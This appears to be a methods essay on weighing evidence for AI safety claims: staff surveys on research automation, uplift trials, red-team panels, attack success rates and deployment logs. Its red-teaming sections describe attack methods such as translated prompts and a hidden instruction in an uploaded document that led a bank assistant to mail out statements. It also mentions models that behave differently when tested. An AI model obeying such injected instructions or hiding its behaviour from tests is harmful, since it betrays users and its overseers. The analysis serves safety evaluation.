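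That number is absurd, because colleagues' answers are not independent. They use the same tools, read the same internal messages and have had the model for the same short time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they all share a blind spot, such as underrating what better scaffolding can do, and would all say no even if the model qualified. Then, if the model qualifies, the probability of sixteen noes is at least 20%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 5. Polling 1,600 people would not raise it above 5, because they could all share the same blind spot.

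The design effect is a similar reason for caution. If the correlation between colleagues' answers were 0.3, a figure made up for illustration, 16 colleagues would provide about as much information as three independent respondents.

### Which staff to ask

For earlier models, Anthropic had surveyed mainly power users. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. They estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic describes these estimates as more modest than those from its surveys of power users. The model had become more capable in the meantime, so the lower estimates are probably due more to the change in respondents than to the model.

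Anthropic points out that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. Whom to survey depends on the survey's purpose. If each person reports on their own work, the company needs people from every kind of job, because its threshold concerns research across the whole company. If it wants a forecast about scaffolding, a few people who have built a lot of it are more useful than a random sample of everyone else. Anthropic mixed the two purposes by asking staff, in a single question, to forecast how far engineers could improve the model and then apply that forecast to their own field.

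### Why METR accepted the conclusion

Anthropic's Risk Report concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed, but not because of the survey. METR (2026) states in its summary that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report.

It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any field of research that poses such risks. Details that Anthropic shared privately, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but were not enough. The lack of reports is good evidence because thousands of users outside the company had every reason to report such automation. But Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it had to decide on the release, and later confirmation of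 the conclusion doesn't show that 16 answers were enough to reach it in February.

METR also questioned the inference that if AI cannot replace researchers, it will not greatly speed up research. A survey about replacement cannot support that inference, because AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. No researcher would have been replaced, but progress could speed up enormously. Even a firm no to Anthropic's question would therefore not rule out all of the danger.

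Anthropic didn't treat the result as decisive. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developers' work, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

The terms of METR's review affect how much weight its agreement deserves. METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, though it made no redactions, and could also veto publication because the review process was still a pilot. METR wants to drop this general veto in future. A veto creates a selection effect, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows. But Anthropic let METR say publicly from the start that it was doing the review, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared, and the published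 review is critical.

### The survey on Mythos Preview

Anthropic repeated the survey for its next model, the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (April 2026) reported that one of 18 people thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered these numbers, as they had before, but it held none this time.

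| Answer | Opus 4.6, first answers | Opus 4.6, after follow-up | Mythos Preview, first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already a replacement | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| At least an even chance within three months | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Less likely than that | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The published headline figure rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 because the second survey didn't follow up on people's first answers. The first answers themselves hardly changed, going from 31% to 28%. It is less reassuring that they stayed the same while the model improved so much. Either staff came to expect more of a researcher as the models got better, or the two groups of people differed, or a survey this small can't detect such a change.

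The survey also had a smaller role this time. A new version of Anthropic's policy had set a higher threshold, which a model would meet if it could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement, and Anthropic admits that the basis for it is hard to show to outsiders.

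Daily use provides far more observations than a form does, but it is still a convenience sample. To illustrate the model's limits, Anthropic searched internal reports of problems and picked representative cases. In one, the model told a user that a piece of code was unnecessary, then that it was essential. A simple test showed that the first answer was right. Such cases show that the model makes mistakes a good researcher would avoid, but not how often.

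Anthropic also checked several early claims by staff that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. In each case the contribution was real, but it was smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind. Anthropic notes that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias, the same problem as in the earlier follow-up.

### The fourfold uplift figure

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI help. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. METR describes the source as a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic says it takes the number seriously but estimates that it implies less than a doubling in the pace of AI progress, because research also depends on computing power. It thinks doubling the pace this way would require an uplift roughly ten times as large.

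Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety nonprofit, objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the 4x figure means. It might mean that AI help is as useful as every employee working four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people have to coordinate. Or it might mean that last week's particular tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The author guesses that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times in the first sense, but has little confidence in that number.

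The distinction has large consequences. In Redwood's rough model, making staff L times as fast, with the same computing power for experiments, makes algorithmic research L^0.55 times as fast. Algorithmic research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress in the model, and larger training runs account for the rest. The reported speed-up of 4 would therefore make algorithmic research 4^0.55, or 2.14, times as fast, and overall progress 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3, or about 1.76, times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires a staff speed-up of only 5.3. With a speed-up of 40, ten times the reported figure, overall progress would be 5.4 times as fast, while Anthropic expects about a doubling.

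The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. But even at 0.3, a 40-fold speed-up gives more than a doubling. So either Anthropic has a very different model of AI progress or its survey didn't measure a speed-up in Redwood's sense. The author would expect automated AI research much sooner if the fourfold speed-up were real in that sense, so it matters that the survey left a key term undefined.

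Redwood would rather future surveys question employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them than an unbiased sample of staff. This is defensible because the aim is to learn a fact about the company, not the average opinion in it. But people who have thought hard about AI forecasting may also expect the most from AI, so choosing them could make it harder to tell knowledge from enthusiasm. Redwood's other suggestions avoid this problem. Anthropic could publish the wording of the question and how long people spent on it, or have an outside organisation run the survey.

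### Later system cards

Anthropic seems to have moved away from relying on staff surveys. Its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each have a separate section on an internal survey. Its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do not. Both have sections on the models' shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of how much AI speeds up research, the trend in benchmark scores, and external tests. The internal measures may still draw on staff answers, so the lack of a survey section doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped surveying its staff.

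In both cards, Anthropic concludes that the models remain well below its human researchers and reports that METR's external tests were consistent with this. Several kinds of evidence are better than one small survey, though most of them come from a single company.

### Selection inside a randomised trial

METR's experience with software developers shows that selection can affect even a randomized trial, which seems like the natural remedy for vague opinions about productivity.

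In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun in August 2025 with the same method and newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

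Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain either result. METR nevertheless considers selection a bigger problem than chance error, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect of AI has grown.

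Selection entered at several points:

- More developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.
- Some developers were less likely to finish a task once chance had ruled out AI for it. One finished none of those tasks.

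A hypothetical developer shows how the held-back tasks distort the result. She has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine and a half. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 27.5% of her time. But she is unwilling to do the first three by hand, so she submits only the other seven. The trial's estimate of a 5% saving is correct for those seven, but random assignment can't correct for the three she left out.

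Unfinished tasks can bias a study's result even for the tasks that developers submit. If developers give up on the most laborious tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks submitted with AI and without it are no longer comparable.

The trial is missing the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most, so METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true time saved. A company therefore could not use this trial to show that AI was not accelerating its research, however small the measured effect.

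The size of the bias is harder to judge. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias, but those developers may include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for forecasts. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so their recorded hours are unreliable.

METR is considering several new study designs. Shorter and better-paid trials might persuade more people to follow the rules, and giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing their own. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks would reduce task selection, but even more people would refuse to take part.

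### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

While the trial was losing the people who liked AI most, METR asked a larger group for their opinions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR calls this a convenience sample. It found participants through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, social media, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and METR suspects that those who did may have thought a lot about the topic or hold unusual views on it.

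The survey's median respondent reported getting work done three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR explains the difference with the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same week's output would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1, or 3.9 weeks. That is nearly a fourfold gain in speed, but without AI the person would probably never have built the website. METR guesses that staff at Anthropic may have been answering this way, which would make their fourfold figure much less alarming than Redwood first took it to be.

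Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and expected that factor to reach 2.5 by March 2027. These answers are consistent with each other, and METR dropped only ten people for giving inconsistent ones. But consistent answers can still be wrong. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

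METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or they may now distrust them too much. They may also do work in which AI helps less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

The survey and the trial probably err in opposite directions. Expressed as speeds, the trial's estimates are about 1.22 times for returning developers and 1.04 times for new ones, compared with a median of 3 times in the survey. These figures don't bracket a single true value, because the two studies also differ in their participants, tasks and dates. How to combine such sources is a separate problem.

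### When an effect in volunteers carries over

Almost every trial relies on volunteers, and random assignment doesn't ensure that the result holds for other people. Meng's identity can be used to find when it does, by treating the outcome for each person as the treatment's effect on that person. The volunteers' average effect matches the population's if everyone benefits equally, or if people who benefit more are just as likely to volunteer as those who benefit less. It doesn't matter if the volunteers are younger or richer than other people, unless age or income changes the effect.

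Political scientists have tested how often convenience samples give the right answer. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, compared 20 experiments run both on a sample of the American population and on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Many of the effects were similar. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimates Across Samples*, looked for the reason in 27 pairs of original studies and replications, with 101,745 responses. With some exceptions, the effects differed little between subgroups of people, which is why the convenience samples mostly gave the right answer even when their mix of people differed from the population's.

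This is good news for a company that wants to know how people react to a warning message, since a typical survey experiment also has people read something short and then answer questions. It is a weak precedent for studies of uplift, because how much an AI system helps depends on what people already know, how well they use it and what they are trying to do. Both conditions clearly failed in METR's trial, because the benefit varied from task to task and developers held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

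Anthropic's biology trials for Opus 4.6 show how much the set-up matters. In one, 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to write a plan for a novel biological workflow, and those with access to the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. In another, experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6 critical errors on average. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6, while a group using Opus 4 had two days and made 8.4. Groups with more time made fewer errors. Because the groups were not randomly assigned, nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effects of the time allowed and the people in each group.

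*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a larger trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

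The first limit is chance. The percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 points lower with AI to 6 points higher. Even for these volunteers, the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate.

The condition for carrying the result over is also doubtful. The safety claim concerns people who want to cause harm, and none of them will enrol in a trial and say so. They might persist for months, work in a team or already have some training. If AI helps persistent people more, the volunteers' result understates the danger. If it mainly helps beginners avoid beginners' mistakes, the result overstates the danger from people with training. Both are plausible, so we can't safely argue which way the result is biased, whereas we could for METR's developers. A newer model could also change the effect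 for everyone, and a trial of models from mid-2025 would not reveal that, whoever the volunteers were.

It also matters whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by 1.4. A novice with a 5% chance then goes to 7%, an increase that is hard to detect with 153 people, while a trained person with a 40% chance goes to 56%. The ratio is the same for both, but the trained person's increase in percentage points is eight times as large.

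## Judging red-team panels

The developer chooses the people on a red-team panel, and those people choose which attempts to make. Testing can miss a harm because of either choice. A panel with no Thai speakers will miss failures that happen only in Thai, and so will a panel whose one Thai speaker writes in English because it is quicker.

### Who joins a panel

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) documents an early Anthropic panel in unusual detail. The panel had 324 people in the United States, 307 recruited through Mechanical Turk and the rest through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The freelancers earned $20 an hour.

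Only 115 of the 324 red-team workers filled in a survey about themselves. About two-thirds of those 115 had a college degree, twice the national share. None was under 25, and only one identified as Hispanic. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can link its answers to the red-team attempts and reweight the attempts. The researchers also didn't know the workers' expertise. Some workers asked the model how to make bombs or illegal drugs, and the researchers weren't sure these workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

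*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, compares six exercises, five run by AI developers (including Anthropic) and one held at the hacker conference DEF CON. The organisers picked experts in fields such as national security and healthcare, recruited a crowd online or at an event, or used language models as the attackers. Experts had few limits on their time and sometimes got a version of the model without its safeguards, while crowds had a fixed time and ordinary access. Only half of the exercises published examples of the failures they found, and there is no standard for what developers should disclose.

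Public red-teaming events admit people whom a developer would probably not have hired. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three such events. They found that the public can test only systems that developers have already built, and that the events also teach people how these systems fail. Attendees have presumably chosen to spend a day on AI, so they are a different convenience sample from a hired panel, not a cross-section of users.

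Many tests use ready-made collections of prompts, so the panel is effectively whoever wrote the collection. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such collections. All had a background in computer science, 15 were doctoral students, and 19 worked only on single exchanges, not longer conversations. These 22 are a convenience sample too. The researchers invited 76 people, starting with those whose work was most popular, and only three of the 16 they invited from industry agreed. The interviews are therefore little evidence about testing inside companies. But popular public collections matter beyond their authors' own work, because other people use them to test their models.

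### Which attempts the testers make

In the data that Ganguli and colleagues collected, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts, or about 620 each, compared with about 28 for each of the others. When people contribute such unequal numbers of attempts, the design effect depends on the number of attempts per person averaged over attempts rather than people, which here is at least 500. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of just 0.1 (an invented figure), the whole dataset would estimate the average success rate no more precisely than about 760 independent attempts.

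Paying by the set also rewarded speed. Some workers reused a template and changed a few words each time, which added many attempts but little information.

The panel's data had gaps that more attempts of the same kind would not have filled. Nobody on the panel tried to get the models to write harmful code, even though the models had been trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that don't appear in the panel's data.

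Feffer and colleagues observe that crowds with limited time tend to stay with the risks that are easiest to provoke. Suppose a system fails on 50% of attempts at one kind of harm and 2% of attempts at another. Suppose also that testers have one afternoon, get a bonus for each success, and make 90 attempts at the easy harm and ten at the hard one. They will produce the easy harm about 45 times, but there is an 82% chance they never produce the hard one, which may be more serious.

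### Why a panel's success rate is not a failure rate in use

The 45% success rate in that example depends on the bonus as well as the system. With 50 attempts at each harm, the same testers would have succeeded 26% of the time. Customers' requests would be a different mix, probably with very few attempts at either harm.

To estimate the overall rate in use, we would have to multiply the panel's rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is in use, as with the bank's 3%. We can't learn from a panel how common each kind is, because the testers were paid to make the requests.

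The testers at Anthropic rated about 35% of their attempts successful. This isn't an estimate of how often ordinary conversations with those models would have gone wrong, because the testers were trying to cause harm and, at every turn, saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, a tester who sees two has a 19% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, compared with 10% for a user who sees only one.

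### When success rates can be compared

Developers often use panels to claim that a new system is safer than an old one or a rival's. They compare *attack success rates*, the share of attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say a comparison is meaningful if it has both *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the quantities the two rates estimate are worth comparing, and *measurement validity*, meaning that each rate is a sound estimate of its quantity.

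The researchers' main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and effectively counted as a success if any of them was harmful. The second got only one response. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%. The researchers liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the two success rates measure different things.

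The same problem arises with human panels if one panel has two days and another has two weeks, or if only one can see the system's internal instructions. A developer that wants to compare two systems should give both panels the same goals, time and access, and preferably assign testers to systems at random. Ganguli and colleagues assigned testers at random. They also found that the main differences between models did not come from the most prolific or most skilled testers.

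A red-team result can be invalid because of the prompts used. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation. That evaluation had reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models for prompts about political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts in that category and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

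It can also fail because of the judge. The expected success rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless responses the judge wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

In the researchers' example, two systems each give harmful responses 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. Using the same judge for both systems, or even one with the same overall accuracy on both, is therefore not enough for a fair comparison. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

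In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic judges from the research literature to the same 1,040 responses, 520 each from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand and found attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. Six of the judges put the two models within a percentage point of each other. The other two found larger gaps but disagreed about which model was worse.

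| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the researcher had not counted as successes. Nearly all appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference found by OpenAI's tool was statistically significant. The labels used as the reference come from one person and may themselves be wrong.

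People disagree about what counts as harm, which is part of the problem. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Human judges also disagree about individual attempts. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attempts on Anthropic's models, their agreement with the original testers on a five-point scale was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

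The apparent results from Anthropic's panel also depended on the measure. Larger models trained on human feedback were harder to break than smaller ones according to an automatic harmfulness score, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one reproduced failure needs no rate.

### Harms that the test leaves out

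Even a valid comparison covers only the harms somebody thought to test. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a test can be sound within its scope and still provide no evidence about much of the population that uses the system. A test's scope comes from its *threat model*, the set of harms, attacks and settings its designers had in mind. The *threat-model coverage gap* is Gaikwad's term for the difference between the population the designers had in mind and the one that uses the system.

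Two of Gaikwad's precedents come from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the evidence on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people, and the calibration was sound for them. The devices had been in clinical use for decades when a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

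Gaikwad mainly argues against the idea that automated attackers can replace human testers because they find more failures at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts that automation searches a fixed list of harms better than people do, but argues that it can't identify harms missing from the list. People from other places and professions are more likely to notice those harms.

To test whether such a gap exists in a current model, Gaikwad gave a small Llama model 75 HarmBench prompts in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An automatic classifier found no unsafe responses in English and 35 among the 375 in the other languages. The English result puts an upper bound of 3.9% on the failure rate for English prompts of that kind, but the combined rate in the other five languages was 9.3%.

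Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 responses as independent, although they come from the same 75 prompts. The result also holds under a simpler check that compares other languages with English, which had no unsafe responses. Tagalog had five, the fewest of the non-English languages. If failures were equally likely in English and Tagalog, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five were in Tagalog. For Swahili and Bengali, with eight each, the chance would be 1 in 256.

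Other weaknesses are more serious. No native speaker checked the responses, and the classifier may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. Gaikwad also dropped 25 prompts about copyright because the model reproduced song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent ones in Yoruba. The reason is sensible, but including those prompts would have added failures in English and narrowed the gap. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof, and it is convincing as one.

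It is less convincing as support for the argument about people. An automated test built on an English list found these failures once somebody thought to translate the prompts. This shows that a person has to widen the scope, but not that the person must come from the affected community. Gaikwad proposes a better test, which checks whether an automated attacker with an English-centred list finds local harms as often as evaluators who know the place.

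Gaikwad agrees that it helps when developers learn about missed harms after release and repair them, but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. The people the panel left out may therefore be missing from the incident reports too.

### Reading a panel that found nothing

The bank's 30 testers made 1,200 attempts on the repaired assistant without a success. If they shared what they learned and each attempt built on earlier ones, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has also run one trial. The earlier bound of 0.25% assumed 1,200 independent trials. With no success in one trial, the same formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds, which is almost no information. A second trial requires starting again with different people who know nothing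 about the first campaign.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if it would probably have exposed an unsafe system. Its weight depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against systems known to be unsafe and against systems known to be acceptable. It can "succeed" against an acceptable system if, for example, the judge raises a false alarm or counts trivial failures.

Suppose the procedure succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe systems and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as likely on an acceptable system (90%) as on an unsafe one (10%), which is a likelihood ratio of nine in favour of "acceptable". Someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give "unsafe" a probability of 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to provide equally strong evidence on whether a model fails once in 1,000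 prompts or once in 2,000.

Now suppose the procedure succeeds on 85% of acceptable systems. A clean campaign then has a probability of 10% if the system is unsafe and 15% if it is acceptable, so it favours "acceptable" by a factor of only 1.5 and lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 50% to 40%. The panel breaks unsafe systems as often as before, but it also breaks most acceptable ones, so its failure to break this one is weak evidence that the system is acceptable.

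| Success on unsafe systems | Success on acceptable systems | Clean campaigns | Factor in favour of "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 81 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |
| 20% | 2% | 1 | 1.2 |

The bottom row describes a panel that rarely succeeds on anything. A clean result from it is only weak evidence of safety, but a success would multiply the odds of "unsafe" by ten.

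All these rates are invented, as Kaur's are. Nobody can weigh a clean result without knowing how often the panel succeeds against unsafe systems. To measure that rate, a developer needs a *positive control*, a system that it knows to be unsafe and gives to the panel under the same conditions. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

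The bank already has a positive control in the unrepaired assistant. It could recruit ten new teams, tell them nothing about hidden instructions, and count how many find the flaw. It should not use the original 30 testers, because they know where the flaw is. If nine teams succeed, the estimate is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 55% to nearly 100%. Assuming a 10% success rate on acceptable systems, a campaign that found no flaw would favour "acceptable" by a factor of only two at the lower end, so ten control campaigns are barely enough.

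The rate on acceptable systems is harder to measure, because somebody has to know that a system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit when the rate is unavailable. If the rate is at most 30% on acceptable systems and 90% on unsafe ones, a clean campaign favours "acceptable" by a factor of at least seven.

CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards might always include a version without them. That version is a useful control, but an easy one to break. If the panel can't get harmful answers even from the unguarded version, something is wrong with the testers, the prompts or the judge. If it can, that shows little about whether the panel would get past safeguards with a subtle flaw. A control should be about as hard to break as safeguards with the flaw the developer is worried about.

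Even a good control is limited, because the real flaw may differ in kind from the planted one. Kaur warns that a model that behaves differently when it detects a test may be harder to expose than the control. Repeated campaigns are also less independent than they look if the testers share a blind spot, as colleagues answering a survey may. Suppose one unsafe system in 20 has a flaw that nobody in the testers' community would look for, and the procedure's overall success rate on unsafe systems is still 90%. Two clean campaigns then favour "acceptable" by a factor of about 15 instead of 81, and a third adds no further support.

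### Estimating what a panel missed

When a panel finds failures, how often each type appears gives some information about the types it missed. Suppose testers file 1,000 reports, the developer sorts them by type of failure, and 60 types appear only once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next report is of a new type is 60/1,000, or 6%.

If any one of the 1,000 reports had arrived last, it would have been of a new type only if no other report shared its type, which is true of 60 of them. If the order of the reports doesn't matter, the next report should be of a new type about 6% of the time.

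The 6% applies to further reports from the same people working in the same way, so it isn't the chance that a customer will encounter a new failure. If nobody on the panel writes in Yoruba, for example, failures that occur only in Yoruba contribute nothing to it. The 6% also isn't the share of types that the panel missed, because it could come from 60 unseen types that each make up 0.1% of reports or from 6,000 that each make up 0.001%.

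Repetition can make the estimate far too low. If every tester filed each report twice, none of the types in the 2,000 reports would appear only once, and the estimate would fall to zero although the panel had found nothing more. The workers who reused templates at Anthropic would have had a similar but milder effect. Counting testers instead of reports avoids much of the problem. Suppose there are 30 testers and 45 types that only one tester reported. By the same reasoning, another tester of the same kind would add about 45/30, or 1.5, new types.

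The estimate also depends on what counts as a type, because finer categories produce more types that appear only once, which raises it. When reviewers sorted Anthropic's red-team attempts using a list of 20 topics, they often used the label "Other", so even a long list made in advance left many attempts unclassified.

*Capture-recapture* estimates the total number of types by comparing two panels. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose one panel finds 40 types of failure, another finds 50, and 20 types are on both lists. The second panel found half of the first panel's types. If it found half of all types, and it found 50, there must be about 100:

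total types ≈ 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The panels found 70 different types between them, so they missed about 30 of an estimated 100. Chance alone makes that estimate uncertain by roughly 20 types in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the failure types one panel found were no easier for the other panel to find than the rest. Panels from the same community rarely meet this condition. Their members have read the same papers, speak the same languages and worry about the same harms, so they tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones. Suppose the system has 200 types of failure, and nobody in this community would look for 100 of them. Of the other 100, one panel finds 40 and the other independently finds 50, with about 20 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the estimate is again 100, although the true number is 200.

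Shared habits can lower the estimate even among the types that the panels do look for, making their list appear more complete. If both panels start with the same well-known weaknesses and have 30 types in common instead of 20, the estimate falls to 67. With 40 in common, it falls to 50, which suggests that the second panel found everything.

The estimate from similar panels is therefore best read as a rough minimum. A developer can test it by recruiting the second panel differently, for example by choosing nurses who speak Swahili if the first panel consisted of computer scientists who write in English. Panels chosen to search in different places may overlap so little that the estimate comes out too high. If they have only ten types of failure in common, the estimate is 200. Even if that total is unreliable, the exercise is useful because the developer can repair any new type of failure the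 nurses find.

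## Judging logs from a single deployment

A log records requests that users made for their own purposes, so unlike a red-team panel, it can show how common each kind of request is, at least for one product over one period. But an analysed log is rarely complete. It contains a failure only if the conversation took place in the product being studied, the user consented, and the conversation was neither deleted nor excluded by the analysts. A grader then has to recognise the failure for it to be counted.

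### How a conversation gets into the log

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps for a log at OpenAI, where they work. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with one of four "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out:

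- ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models
- Temporary Chats, a mode that users choose for individual conversations
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which their software couldn't process.

The researchers conclude that their estimates are "most representative of this filtered slice of production traffic". This limit is serious for some failures. The bank's assistant, for example, mailed out account statements when a customer uploaded a document with a hidden instruction. A log without attachments would contain no failures of that kind, however many conversations it held. Temporary Chats may also differ from the rest, since people have a reason to choose them for sensitive subjects.

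Analysts of public logs make exclusions too. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat, a public collection. Its analysts kept the 478,498 in English, dropped those that the chatbot refused at once and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. These choices suit a study of how ordinary requests go wrong, but the random sample represents only the conversations that were left, so its failure rate does not cover attempts to misuse the chatbot.

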